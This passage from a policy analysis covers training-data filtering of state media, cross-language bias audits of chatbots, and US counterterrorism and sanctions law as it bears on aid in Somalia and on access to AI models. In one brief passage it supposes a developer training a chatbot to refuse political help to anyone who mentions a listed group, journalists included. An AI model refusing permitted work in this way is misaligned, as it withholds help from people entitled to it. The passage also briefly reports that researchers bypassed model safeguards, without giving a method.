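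A filter by topic deletes posts on Russian forums that criticise the war, along with the state broadcaster's reports. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance. They have not tested the model for political bias, so nobody knows whether the filter worked. In China's case, a list of banned websites would miss most of the scripted text, because little of it is on official sites. Matching the text itself would catch more, but it would also remove foreign articles that quote a script in order to criticise it.

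Filtering is also a political choice, as its critics say. Tilde regards the removal of sanctioned sites as a legal obligation, so governments decided part of what went into its model's training data. The EU also helped fund the project, though nothing suggests that it asked for the filter. A rule against all state-funded media would also exclude BBC Persian, which Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how chatbots discuss Iran in Persian, labels as UK-funded. Few developers would want to treat BBC Persian like an Iranian state agency, so someone has to judge how much control a government has over an outlet's reporting.

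Leaving the training data unfiltered is not neutral either, because it favours publishers that can afford to give their text away. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or sue AI companies that copy their work. A developer that filters can at least publish its criteria and apply them to every government, including its own, which would let outsiders contest the result.

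Reweighting is a gentler option, in which the developer keeps the state text but trains the model on independent sources more often. But the languages with the most censorship have the least independent text, and repeating it uses computing power without adding much information. Tilde, which repeated text from small languages for other reasons, stopped at 2.5 times partly because models begin to memorise text repeated three or four times. The developer also has to decide which sources count as independent.

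Comparing a model's answers across languages takes less work than examining its training data, and outsiders can do it without access to that data. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four related models on ten Russian wartime narratives. When the questions were in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the claims least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most firmly. With only ten narratives, the ranking could easily change, but it would be unwise to assume that a model made for Ukrainians is safe in every language they speak.

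Comparing a model's answers in two languages can't show which answer is right, and it misses a model that is slanted in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small gap on China because its English answers already praise the political system. The replication's *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing different models' answers in the same language. A developer could also close the gap without removing the slant, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers. Chinese users would then get whatever slant the English text has, and auditors would lose the easiest sign that something was wrong.

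## Aid under counterterrorism law: Somalia and the campaign for exemptions

Fear of a penalty seems to make Chinese developers refuse more than their government needs. Aid organisations have faced similar pressure for over two decades from counterterrorism laws, under which their staff can be imprisoned for helping groups listed as terrorist. Many stayed away from places where these laws might apply. Some also campaigned for humanitarian exemptions, which are clauses that let aid proceed where a listed group is present. Somalia was the first big test of both responses.

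### The US material support statute

American law makes it a crime to give "material support or resources" to a group that the Secretary of State has listed as a foreign terrorist organisation. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading judgment on this crime, quotes the definition, which covers "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", including weapons, money, lodging, training, expert advice, transport and personnel. The only exceptions are medicine and religious materials, so food and tents count as support.

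Congress built the law in two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service, banning support for particular terrorist crimes in 1994 and adding a ban on support for listed groups in 1996. A House committee justified the second ban on the grounds that money and other support are fungible, so a group that receives free food can spend its own money on guns. The 1994 act exempted humanitarian assistance to people not directly involved in terrorism, but Congress removed that exception in 1996.

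Under the 1994 act, a prosecutor must show that the defendant knew or intended that the support would serve a terrorist act. The 1996 offence, in the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, requires only that the defendant knew the group was designated or had engaged in terrorism. Its maximum sentence is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.

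Suppose an aid worker pays a fee at a checkpoint, knowing that a listed group runs it, only so that a lorry of maize can reach a hungry town. As the statute is written, that purpose is no defence.

Other donor countries generally set a higher bar for liability than the United States. EU rules require knowledge that the support will contribute to a group's crimes, the UK requires reasonable cause to suspect it, and Australia requires recklessness. In *Counter-terrorism and humanitarian action*, a policy brief from the Overseas Development Institute in London, Pantuliano, Mackintosh and colleagues (2011) judged the American law by far the most dangerous for aid organisations. That law also applies to acts committed outside the United States.

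American courts have read the exception for medicine narrowly, holding in criminal cases against doctors who supported al-Qaeda that it covered medicine but not medical treatment. But a court in a civil case remarked that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, could treat wounded Hamas fighters without breaking the law, because it would be helping patients and not a terrorist group. That remark did not bind other courts, though Pantuliano and colleagues think judges would probably treat an independent charity differently from a sympathiser.

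Economic sanctions are legally separate from the ban on material support. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces sanctions and can license payments that they would otherwise forbid. The Justice Department prosecutes material support, and this division of labour caused a lot of trouble in Somalia.

### Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

In 1998 the Humanitarian Law Project (a human rights group), five other organisations and two American citizens sued the US government. The ICRC's *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a teaching case with extracts from the judgment, describes what they wanted to do. They planned to train members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to campaign politically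 for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka. The government had listed both the PKK and the Tamil Tigers as terrorist organisations.

The plaintiffs asked for a ruling in advance, so they were not on trial, and nobody disputed that their intentions were innocent. Lower courts repeatedly found parts of the statute too vague, but the Supreme Court ruled for the government in June 2010.

The majority first held that the lessons were plainly "training" and "expert advice", because they would teach a specific skill. It then explained why Congress could ban even peaceful help without violating the right to free speech. It reasoned that support frees resources a group can use for violence, gives the group legitimacy that helps it recruit and raise money, and angers allies, in this case Turkey. The PKK might use its new skills to open peace talks and gain time to rearm, or to obtain relief money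 and spend it on fighting. The majority gave the example of a UN refugee camp in northern Iraq that had to close after the PKK took control of it.

The ruling left independent advocacy lawful. *Political Speech in the 21st Century*, a law review article critical of the decision, notes that the Court gave this assurance in response to free speech objections. An American may therefore publish an essay arguing that the PKK's cause is just, provided the PKK does not direct or coordinate it, but could be committing a crime by teaching the PKK the same arguments.

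Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor. He denied that lessons in petitioning the UN are fungible as cash or food is, and pointed out that the government had offered no empirical evidence that they were. By his account, the majority's only evidence was one reference to a book saying that the PKK had once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it. He also thought the argument from legitimacy had no natural limit, since an independent essay can legitimise a group just as a coordinated one can. And the freedom to act without coordination is little use to a teacher, who cannot organise a class without speaking to the students. Breyer would have required proof that defendants knew their help was significantly likely to serve the group's terrorist aims.

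The majority's reasoning is persuasive about teaching a listed group to claim relief money, because the group could end up with cash. It is much less persuasive about teaching the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians. Breyer's complaint about evidence seems right, and the majority mostly answered that Congress had already made the judgment.

The case alarmed aid organisations because some of them do what the plaintiffs wanted to do. The ICRC teaches armed groups the laws of war, and in a teaching case it asks students whether its work with such groups could now be criminal. Talking to a listed group about access remained legal, as Pantuliano and colleagues found no ban on it in any of the laws they examined. But people feared consequences beyond those set out in the ruling. After it came out, one European organisation lost a recruit who held a US residence permit and feared for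 her immigration status.

### Somalia from 2008 to 2011

By the time of the ruling, aid organisations in Somalia had spent two years working out how the statute applied to them. Al-Shabaab controlled most of the south and centre of the country, so almost any relief effort there involved its checkpoints, local officials and taxes.

| Date | Governments, the UN and aid agencies | Al-Shabaab |
|---|---|---|
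| February 2008 | The US lists al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation | |
| October 2008 | | Expels two American aid organisations |
| Mid-2009 | The US stops processing new aid grants | |
| November 2009 | The World Food Programme suspends work in al-Shabaab areas | |
| January 2010 | | Expels the World Food Programme |
| March 2010 | The Security Council exempts some aid from its Somalia sanctions | |
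| April 2010 | The US imposes its own Somalia sanctions without the exemption | |
| July 2011 | The UN declares famine and the US Treasury licenses US-funded aid | |
| November 2011 | | Expels 16 more organisations |

Mackintosh and Duplat (2013) give the fullest account of these years in *Study of the Impact of Donor Counter-Terrorism Measures on Principled Humanitarian Action*. They explain that after the listing, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and its partners could be committing a crime if a single sack of food was diverted or if they made one payment to a local authority. USAID reviewed its projects, stopped processing new grants in mid-2009 and let existing ones lapse. Negotiations over new terms took seven months.

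US aid to Somalia fell by 88% in two years, from about $237 million in 2008 to $99 million in 2009 and $29 million in 2010. Over the same period the combined contributions of the European Union, Japan and the UK rose by 18%, so donors had not generally lost interest in Somalia. Most of the remaining American money went to the north, which was more stable and less needy. At least three American organisations left the south in 2010 and gave lack of funds as one of their reasons.

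The effect on food supplies was quick. In September 2009 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, needed 48,000 tonnes of food for three million Somalis but distributed about 22,000 tonnes to 1.3 million. Older funding agreements reduced the effect for a while.

The American worry about diversion had some basis. In March 2010 a UN monitoring group alleged that three contractors were diverting more than half of all food aid in Somalia, which WFP disputed. Donors then became even more cautious, and the UN's 2011 aid appeal was 23% smaller than its 2010 appeal, despite a worsening drought.

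### How much each cause contributed to the famine

The famine killed an estimated 258,000 people. So many Somalis ran short of food because of drought, war and high world food prices. Relief also came late, although famine monitors had issued warnings for 11 months before famine was declared. Al-Shabaab and the donors share the blame for the delay.

Al-Shabaab's restrictions were probably the larger obstacle to aid in the areas it held. Mackintosh and Duplat, who studied the harm done by counterterrorism measures, say that access restrictions imposed by whoever controls an area affect people's lives far more than those measures do. By January 2010 the group had expelled WFP, the agency best able to move food in bulk. Even if the United States had restored all its funding that spring, much of the food would have had no obvious way in.

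But WFP figures for September 2009 show that the money ran short before the expulsion. It is also unclear how far al-Shabaab caused WFP's withdrawal that November. WFP blamed the group's restrictions, while some observers suspected that the agency wanted to avoid liability under American law. Mackintosh and Duplat quote an evaluation of the drought response that described the lack of funds between August 2010 and June 2011 as a major constraint on early action.

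The two causes may have reinforced each other. Al-Shabaab expelled its first American organisations eight months after the US listing. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Neutrality undermined* identifies them as CARE and International Medical Corps, and reports that the group accused them of spying that led to one of its leaders being killed in a US air strike. That accusation had more to do with the war than with any list, but many aid workers believed the listing and the sanctions had made them look like a party to the conflict. Aid organisations had also been too close to political and military efforts in Somalia for years before 2008, which would have damaged their reputation for neutrality anyway.

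The response to the UN's declaration of famine is the best evidence about the role of the law. Within weeks, the US Treasury issued a licence and the UN doubled its appeal to more than $1 billion. Donors eventually gave $1.3 billion. One aid organisation's budget grew fifteenfold in a few months, and its donor asked it to deliver planeloads of goods it had never ordered and could inspect only on landing in Mogadishu. Congress had not changed the material support statute, so governments had more freedom to act in 2010 than they used, and it took public pressure to make them use it.

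Mackintosh and Duplat conclude that nobody can determine how much the fall in aid contributed to the famine, but that "some relationship cannot be discounted". This is fair. American policy very probably made the relief smaller and later than it could have been, though it did not cause the drought or keep WFP out.

### How aid organisations adapted

Mackintosh and Duplat wrote their study for OCHA and the Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC), a large aid organisation. Over a year, the research team interviewed more than 170 aid workers, academics, lawyers and officials by telephone, and did further interviews in Somalia, Kenya, Israel and the Palestinian territories. The NRC's *Principles Under Pressure* (2018) updated the work on a smaller scale, with 40 interviews and 169 online survey responses. Its main field sites were Iraq, Nigeria and Somalia.

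Neither study used a random sample, and people hurt by the rules had more reason to take part. The organisations behind both studies also had an interest in the results. But the interviewees spoke anonymously about conduct that might be criminal, which is hard to study in any other way. The results are good evidence of what organisations do, but weak evidence of how often.

The most serious way aid agencies adapted was by avoiding certain areas. During the 2011 drought, several large organisations sent a disproportionate share of their aid to Kenya and Ethiopia, partly because of counterterrorism concerns in Somalia. In 2018, interviewees described agencies similarly crowding into government-held territory in Afghanistan, Nigeria and Somalia. Some who worked in Somalia thought they were no better placed to help in al-Shabaab's strongholds than they had been in 2011. Agencies that stay in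 government-held areas breach the principle of impartiality and can lose access, as they did with many Taliban in Afghanistan.

Counterterrorism law is only part of the explanation. In north-east Nigeria, the government stopped organisations from dealing with the armed group Boko Haram and often insisted on military escorts outside the city of Maiduguri. One interviewee admitted that it was hard to say agencies could not get into Boko Haram's areas, because nobody had asked. In Somalia, aid workers also feared attack, though some wondered whether their colleagues understood the danger accurately after so many years away.

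The uncertainty led to self-censorship within aid organisations. In Gaza, where Hamas ran the ministries, aid workers had to guess whether they could attend a coordination meeting with an official present, or mend broken windows in a government school. Some coordination meetings had no minutes. Donors gave advice on paper without a letterhead, or agreed to things verbally but declined to put them in writing. People who asked for a ruling tended to get no reply or a very cautious one, so many stopped asking.

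In the 2018 survey, 78% of respondents said that counterterrorism regulations directly affected their work, and 46% said that the regulations did not give them clear directions. NRC describes the result as "don't ask, don't tell". This suits both sides as long as nothing goes wrong, because a donor can praise work in dangerous areas without approving the payments it requires, and an organisation can keep working without being refused permission. If something does go wrong, the organisation carries most of the legal risk.

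Some people in the field defended the rules. The head of one large organisation told Mackintosh and Duplat that the Somalia sanctions had improved accountability. Neutrality also requires keeping aid out of fighters' hands, so humanitarians and counterterrorism officials share some goals. But most aid workers doubted that accountability was donors' main concern, because donors appeared untroubled by similar levels of diversion in areas that the Somali government held.

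### The campaign for exemptions

Aid organisations won their first exemption from Security Council sanctions in March 2010, after what NRC calls a concerted advocacy campaign. The Council had imposed sanctions on people and groups who threatened the peace in Somalia or obstructed aid. Resolution 1916 exempted payments needed for "the timely delivery of urgently needed humanitarian assistance in Somalia" from the ban on giving them money. Aid organisations did not have to apply for the exemption, as they would for a licence. In effect, the Council decided that the aid was worth letting some money reach al-Shabaab.

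The exemption covered only UN agencies, organisations with observer status at the General Assembly (such as the ICRC), and their implementing partners. It left out MSF, which was neither part of the UN nor working for it. The resolution also asked the UN's humanitarian coordinator to report every 120 days, so in practice aid organisations had to pass on information about payments and diverted goods. Many disliked this because it involved them in the sanctions against one side in a war. Their reports were irregular and rather brief.

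Each country then had to write the exemption into its own law. The EU copied it word for word. The UK added a requirement that the person providing the money believe the payment is necessary and have no reasonable cause to think otherwise. The United States, which accounted for the largest share of the fall in funds, left the exemption out of its order of April 2010 and also overrode the usual protection in American sanctions law for donated food, clothing and medicine. The gap in American law remained until the famine began, 16 months after the Council had acted.

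InterAction, an alliance of American aid organisations, lobbied Washington unsuccessfully for a general licence, which permits a whole class of payments without individual applications. On 29 July 2011 the Treasury licensed only the State Department, USAID and the organisations they funded. A charity that relied on private donations had to apply for its own licence or trust official assurances. OFAC announced that accidental payments would not be "a focus" of enforcement, and the State Department promised that good-faith efforts to deliver food would not risk prosecution. These assurances had some value, but neither bound the Justice Department, which had the power to prosecute.

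After Somalia, the campaign stalled for years. In 2018, still only one Security Council counterterrorism resolution had an exemption for humanitarian activities (International Peace Institute 2018). This was partly because aid organisations disagreed. Some feared that exempting particular activities would imply that all others were forbidden. Others thought that asking for exemptions conceded too much, because the laws of war already allow impartial relief. In Somalia, organisations that wanted a broader exemption asked donors, who told them not to press for more because Syria had no exemption at all. The organisations dropped the subject for fear of losing the exemption they had.

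Donors also kept asking for fresh evidence of harm, which aid organisations found hard to provide. Organisations that had avoided areas under listed groups had no cancelled projects there to point to, so the harm was hardest to document where it had kept them out entirely. Others had stayed and paid fees, and could show the harm only by admitting to the payments.

Within governments, opposition to change usually came from officials who were not responsible for aid. Pantuliano and colleagues found that many donor officials in humanitarian departments sympathised with the organisations they funded, but that finance, interior and justice ministries had more power. Those ministries are responsible for preventing terrorist financing, not for relieving hunger, so their caution is understandable. A campaign can therefore fail even if it persuades the aid officials it deals with.

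Exemptions began to appear elsewhere. The EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism exempted impartial humanitarian organisations, and Australia and New Zealand made limited exceptions in their laws. *Respecting international humanitarian law and safeguarding humanitarian action in counterterrorism measures* (2021) presents two further Security Council resolutions, 2462 and 2482, as a way forward.

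The larger gains came after that. In December 2021, resolution 2615 exempted humanitarian aid to Afghanistan from the sanctions on the Taliban, who had just taken over the country. A year later, resolution 2664 created an exemption from asset freezes across the UN's sanctions regimes, so campaigners no longer had to seek a separate one for each war. The Council at first applied this exemption to the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda for only two years, but kept it in force with resolution 2761 in 2024. The US Treasury also issued general licences for aid across many of its sanctions programmes, roughly what InterAction had failed to get for Somalia.

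### Banks that refuse lawful payments

An exemption allows a bank to move money for an aid organisation but does not oblige it to. The fees on a transfer to Syria or Somalia are small, but a bank penalised for breaking American sanctions could lose its licence to operate in the United States. This worries foreign banks too, because most dollar payments pass through the United States. It is therefore sensible for a bank to refuse even a legal payment. AI companies that sell their services abroad face a similar calculation under sanctions law.

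International standards made matters worse. In 2001 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against terrorist financing, described charities as particularly vulnerable to abuse. It softened that description in 2016 and asked governments to match their rules to the risk. Two years later, the Norwegian Refugee Council found that charities' access to banking had not improved.

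Mackintosh and Duplat describe how banks check charities. Software searches databases that draw on press reports and unconfirmed material from the internet, and a blog that mentions a charity alongside a listed person may be enough to get the charity flagged. The charity has no right to a review. Some private banks said in confidence that they would not transfer money for Muslim organisations, even to countries under no sanctions. Other Islamic charities waited up to three months while a bank investigated a payment, and sometimes had to pay for the investigation after it cleared them.

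One organisation told NRC that the bank handling its transfers to Syria stopped without warning in December 2017, when many bills were due. Its work fell about six weeks behind. It found a second bank, which also stopped after a few months, and then a third. Some of the money in such cases comes from governments whose own counterterrorism laws make banks afraid to transfer it.

Many organisations that could not use banks turned to hawala, a traditional network of money brokers, which charged 3% to 4% in opposition-held parts of Syria. One aid worker twice carried €500,000 into the country under their clothes and refused to do it a third time. Cash and payments through informal brokers are harder to trace than bank transfers, and large sums stored in warehouses attract looters. The banks' caution may therefore increase the risk of money reaching armed groups, which the rules are meant to reduce.

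Better guidance might help a little, since some banks misunderstand what regulators expect of them, but it would not change their incentive to refuse.

### Criminal law and new listings

UN exemptions apply to UN sanctions and Treasury licences to American sanctions, but neither changes a country's criminal law. Mackintosh and Duplat made this point about Somalia, where a payment could be exempt under resolution 1916 and still be a crime in any country that had separately listed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation. The most important example is the US material support statute, which in August 2026 still required a defendant to know only of the group's terrorist designation or its terrorism, as it had when the Supreme Court decided Holder.

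An aid organisation's legal position can therefore change in a day even if its work stays the same. In 2025 the United States listed the Houthis, the movement that rules Sanaa and most of northern Yemen, as a foreign terrorist organisation. They were already the authority that aid workers had to deal with over roads, ports and permits, as al-Shabaab was when it was listed in 2008. Paying a fee to a Houthi-run office or training its health officials now raises the same questions under the statute as the lorry at the checkpoint.

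The UN exemption and the Treasury's general licences give aid organisations in Yemen protections that those in Somalia lacked. Prosecutors have also brought few material support cases against humanitarian actors, according to Pantuliano and colleagues, and most of the early ones concerned Islamic charities that the government accused of links to a listed group. The largest was the Holy Land Foundation, whose directors received sentences of up to 65 years for supporting Hamas through local charity committees in the West Bank.

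An established organisation with good lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is unlikely to be prosecuted over its work in Yemen. A small Yemeni charity or a Muslim charity based in Britain has fewer lawyers and less reason to be confident. Both also depend on banks and donors, which judge the risk for themselves. In Somalia, funding for aid agencies stopped without the United States having to prosecute any of them.

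## Sanctions law and access to AI models

Sanctions may forbid an American AI company from serving a person who asks its model a question, so the company has to work out whether answering would be legal. Aid organisations in Somalia faced a similar problem when they had to work out whether paying a checkpoint fee was a crime.

### What the law forbids

US sanctions apply to places and to named people. Iran is the most fully documented case of a ban on a place. The *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR) ban the supply of goods, technology or services to Iran from the United States or by Americans anywhere. The ban on named people applies wherever they live. It covers services "by, to, or for the benefit of" anyone whose property OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, has blocked. The Iranian government is blocked as a whole, including agencies that appear on no list.

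Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know its customer was sanctioned. But when a service reaches Iran through another country, the ban applies only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, where the service was going.

Under sanctions law, advice counts as a service. In September 2026 a person agreed to pay $1,427,230 to settle a case that centred on management consulting for an Iranian software company, according to OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). A chatbot that answers business questions provides a similar service.

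### Whether an answer is "informational material"

In 1988, Congress took away the president's power to block trade in "informational materials". Pryor Cashman's *Get Your Popcorn Ready* recounts that Representative Howard Berman introduced the amendment in response to OFAC's seizures of magazines and books. Congress extended the exemption to newer media in 1994, according to Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024).

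OFAC reads the exemption as covering only works "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and excluding help with creating or substantially altering them. OFAC wrote this rule with films and books in mind, but its rulings on databases and lectures suggest how it would treat a chatbot.

OFAC's *Guidance on Informational Materials* treated an online index of journal articles as exempt, along with its search function, provided that the function only searched and sorted the exempt material. In *Case No. IA-2012-293259-1*, about selling the University of Tehran access to a legal database, OFAC added that nobody may create the content at an Iranian person's request. OFAC was stricter about lectures, telling some American academics in *Case No. IA-2016-325474-1* that they would need a licence to give talks in Iran based on published engineering papers.

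A chatbot's answer is much closer to the lecture than to the index because, although it may draw entirely on published work, it doesn't exist until the user asks for it. On OFAC's reading, most chatbot answers therefore almost certainly fall outside the exemption. A separate licence for publishers doesn't solve this problem. Under the eCFR's *Authorized transactions necessary and ordinarily incident to publishing*, the licence excludes individualised services such as legal advice or consulting, even when the customer receives them as information.

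A company could challenge that reading in court. The statute protects "any information" in any format. It does not require that the work already exist, as *Notable Applications of Definition of Information or Informational Materials* also points out. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have owed less deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes. The argument seems respectable, but a company would have to risk a penalty or pay for a lawsuit to gain customers who would bring in very little revenue.

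### The Iran communications licence

OFAC has also licensed some internet services for Iranians. It began in 2010 with free tools for personal communication and added paid ones in 2013. In September 2022 it issued General License D-2, which the U.S. Treasury presented as a way to help Iranians resist surveillance and censorship. D-2 dropped the word "personal" and listed more services, including social media, e-learning platforms, automated translation and web maps. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) moved these terms into the permanent rules as section 560.540, which replaced D-2.

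The section permits services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet" and gives examples. Chatbots are not among them, but the words "such as" leave the list open. In its published answers to companies' questions, OFAC (2024) accepts office software and desktop publishing as incident to communication, but not business management software such as payroll programs.

By that standard, a chatbot that translates a letter or drafts an email has a good claim to be covered, but one that reviews a company's accounts probably doesn't. A general-purpose chatbot does both. OFAC requires every program in a software bundle to qualify separately, and if it took the same view of such a chatbot, the provider would have to block some uses or apply for its own licence.

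Such a licence became harder to get in 2026. On 24 August OFAC suspended five Iran licences, including one that had let American universities teach Iranian students online, according to OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). It did not suspend the communications licence. Since 10 September, OFAC has presumed that it will deny individual applications, except where the law requires otherwise or in circumstances such as a risk to life.

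### What providers block

In October 2026 Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app began to see a message that their country was not supported. Until then, Iran's communications ministry had routed traffic around OpenAI's block. Iran's Fars news agency, in a report republished by Gooya News, said that Gemini, Grok and Claude had also been closed to Iranians since their launch. Fars and Iranian officials attribute OpenAI's block to sanctions, but the communications licence makes it unclear how much of the block the law requires.

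In other countries, providers block far more access than sanctions law requires. Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran could not use Anthropic's commercial services, and OpenAI's products were unavailable in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The United States has no general embargo on China. China's own filing rules would keep out an unfiled public chatbot, but they do not stop an American company from selling to a Chinese firm's office in Singapore.

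In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule resembles OFAC's treatment of firms owned by blocked persons, but Anthropic applies it to whole countries.

| Customer | Do US sanctions require an American provider to refuse? |
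|---|---|
| A person or group on OFAC's lists | Yes, unless an exemption or licence applies |
| An Iranian ministry | Yes, except for free public communications services |
| A private user in Iran | Yes, unless the communications licence covers the use |
| An unlisted company in China | No |
| An unlisted Singapore firm with a Chinese majority owner | No |

Anthropic says it limited sales because Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also fears that these companies could serve foreign militaries or train rival models on Claude's outputs. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, although OpenAI's products were already unavailable there.

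The worry about compulsion is reasonable because an AI company can't easily check what a subsidiary does with a model's answers. But ownership is a crude test. It excludes a Chinese-owned maker of kitchen appliances but admits a firm whose 45% Chinese shareholder may have far more influence over it.

The rule is also hard to call neutral. Anthropic wants AI to serve "US and allied strategic interests", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes. An aid organisation that said its food served such interests would lose access to many war zones. Still, no sanctions law required the rule, and Anthropic published it along with its reasons. Anthropic was independent in the sense that it acted on its own stated purposes, even though those purposes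 are close to the government's.

A company's control over its country list also has limits. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order, an export control rather than a sanction, followed reports that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long not treated remote use of software as an export. One customer with staff in Canada sued. The government let selected partners use Mythos again two weeks after the order, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

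### A nurse asks for treatment advice

If a nurse in Shiraz, Iran, asks an American company's chatbot what dose of an antibiotic to give a child, the company would be supplying a service to Iran, so it would need an exemption or a licence.

The exemption for information would cover a published dosing table, but probably not an answer written for her. Another exemption covers donations of articles "such as food, clothing, and medicine", but advice is not an article. American courts made a similar distinction between medicine and medical treatment under the material support law. The communications licence might apply if OFAC considers the chatbot similar to an e-learning platform. If she uses a state hospital's account, OFAC could treat the customer as the Iranian government, and then only a free public service would qualify.

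The company could also apply for its own licence and argue that lives are at risk. In practice, the location block would stop the nurse before she typed the question.

She could instead download an open-weight model and run it on her own computer. The developer's legal position is much stronger here. The weights existed before she asked anything, and software that is outside export controls can qualify as informational material, according to *OFAC Russia FAQ 503*. The communications licence can also authorise published software. Some doubt remains because officials did not write these rules for model weights. After the download, the developer provides no further service that it could withdraw.

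The local model has practical drawbacks. Since June 2024 the licence has excluded laptops above a set level of computing power, because officials feared that people would link them into larger machines. The nurse may therefore have to use a smaller model, which is more likely to get the dose wrong. If the model comes from China, it may also refuse some political questions, though this should matter little for questions about antibiotics.

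### A member of a listed group asks for a petition

Suppose a user in London does unpaid press work for a group on the US terrorism list. He asks the same chatbot to draft a petition for the release of the group's prisoners.

If OFAC has not blocked him personally and he is writing only for himself, list-based sanctions do not obviously forbid an answer. If the petition is for the group, drafting it is a service for the group's benefit. The information exemption again does not apply because the petition does not exist yet, and *OFAC 31 CFR 595.206* notes that the exemption has the same scope across sanctions programmes. The Iran communications licence does not help him either. He could lawfully read a published guide to writing petitions.

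The company also risks criminal prosecution, because drafting the group's petition is close to the teaching at issue in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. But a conviction, unlike a civil sanctions penalty, would require proof of what the company knew.

Checking the user's name against OFAC's lists would not reveal any of this, because the decisive fact is in the conversation. The company could act on it only by monitoring what users write or by training the model to refuse. A cautious developer might make the model refuse political help to anyone who mentions the group, including journalists and the group's critics.

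### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

In November 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. President Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025, as heise online's *Criminal Court* describes. The sanctions applied to the court's British chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

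In May 2025 the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. It also reported that his British bank accounts were blocked (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft did not comment at the time.

Microsoft later disputed the story. Its president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had not ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports the company's argument that the court itself moved Khan's email to Proton. Smith's denial may be compatible with the original story, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one sanctioned official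 lost his account. A company spokesperson did refer to a process that ended in Khan's disconnection, but it is still unclear who made the final decision.

Later in 2025, the International Criminal Court (ICC) confirmed to the press that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative, TechSpot reported. Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions* described the move as pre-emptive, because the US was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court. In 2026, JusticeInfo found that the court still depended significantly on American technology companies for its daily work.

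Even if Microsoft's account is accurate, sanctions on one man led an international court to doubt its main software supplier. A contract would not have helped much, since the supplier has to obey its own government. A court or humanitarian agency that used an American chatbot, for example to sort evidence, would have the same weakness. Switching to a German product still leaves the court dependent on a supplier, but with open-source software it can keep the program and find someone else to run it. Open-weight models offer the same protection, though their quality is somewhat lower.

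### Effects on what models say

The location blocks, the ownership rule and the ICC dispute all concern who may use a service, so they are not evidence that sanctions have changed a model's answers. The closest case is Tilde's removal of EU-sanctioned websites from its training data, but nobody has measured how this affected the model's answers. A researcher could look for an effect of sanctions on chatbots by sending pairs of requests that differ only in whether they name a listed group or a similar unlisted one, much as Liu and colleagues varied the country.

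As of late 2026, OFAC does not appear to have issued a humanitarian licence specifically for AI services. The UN's general exemption for aid, resolution 2664, does not lift the American embargo on Iran. The simplest reform would be for OFAC to add AI assistants to the examples in the communications licence, as it did with web maps in 2022. OFAC is unlikely to do this soon because it has a presumption against new Iran licences.

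A licence would also only allow companies to offer the service, not require them to. An AI company would gain little from serving a nurse in Shiraz and would risk a penalty, as is the case for the banks that turn away aid organisations. OFAC could reduce the risk by stating what checks it expects. It already tells cloud companies supporting licensed communications tools that they generally don't need to investigate each end user, as long as they act on what they learn in the ordinary course of business.

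## Vetting and pledges as conditions of aid money

A government can demand more from an aid organisation it funds than the law requires, because the organisation has to sign a contract to get the money. The contract may require it to vouch for its past conduct, hand over names or adopt a political position, and it often has to impose the same terms on local partners. Some terms also apply to work that other donors fund. An organisation that objects can turn down the grant. If it signs and then breaks a term, it can lose the grant, have to pay it back or face a lawsuit for fraud.

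### Certificates about support for terrorists

Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), a charity that clears landmines and runs development projects, agreed to such a term to get grants from USAID. One grant, in 2012, was for emergency aid in South Sudan, according to the Charity and Security Network, an American group that campaigns on how counterterrorism rules affect charities. The dispute that followed was about Iran and Gaza.

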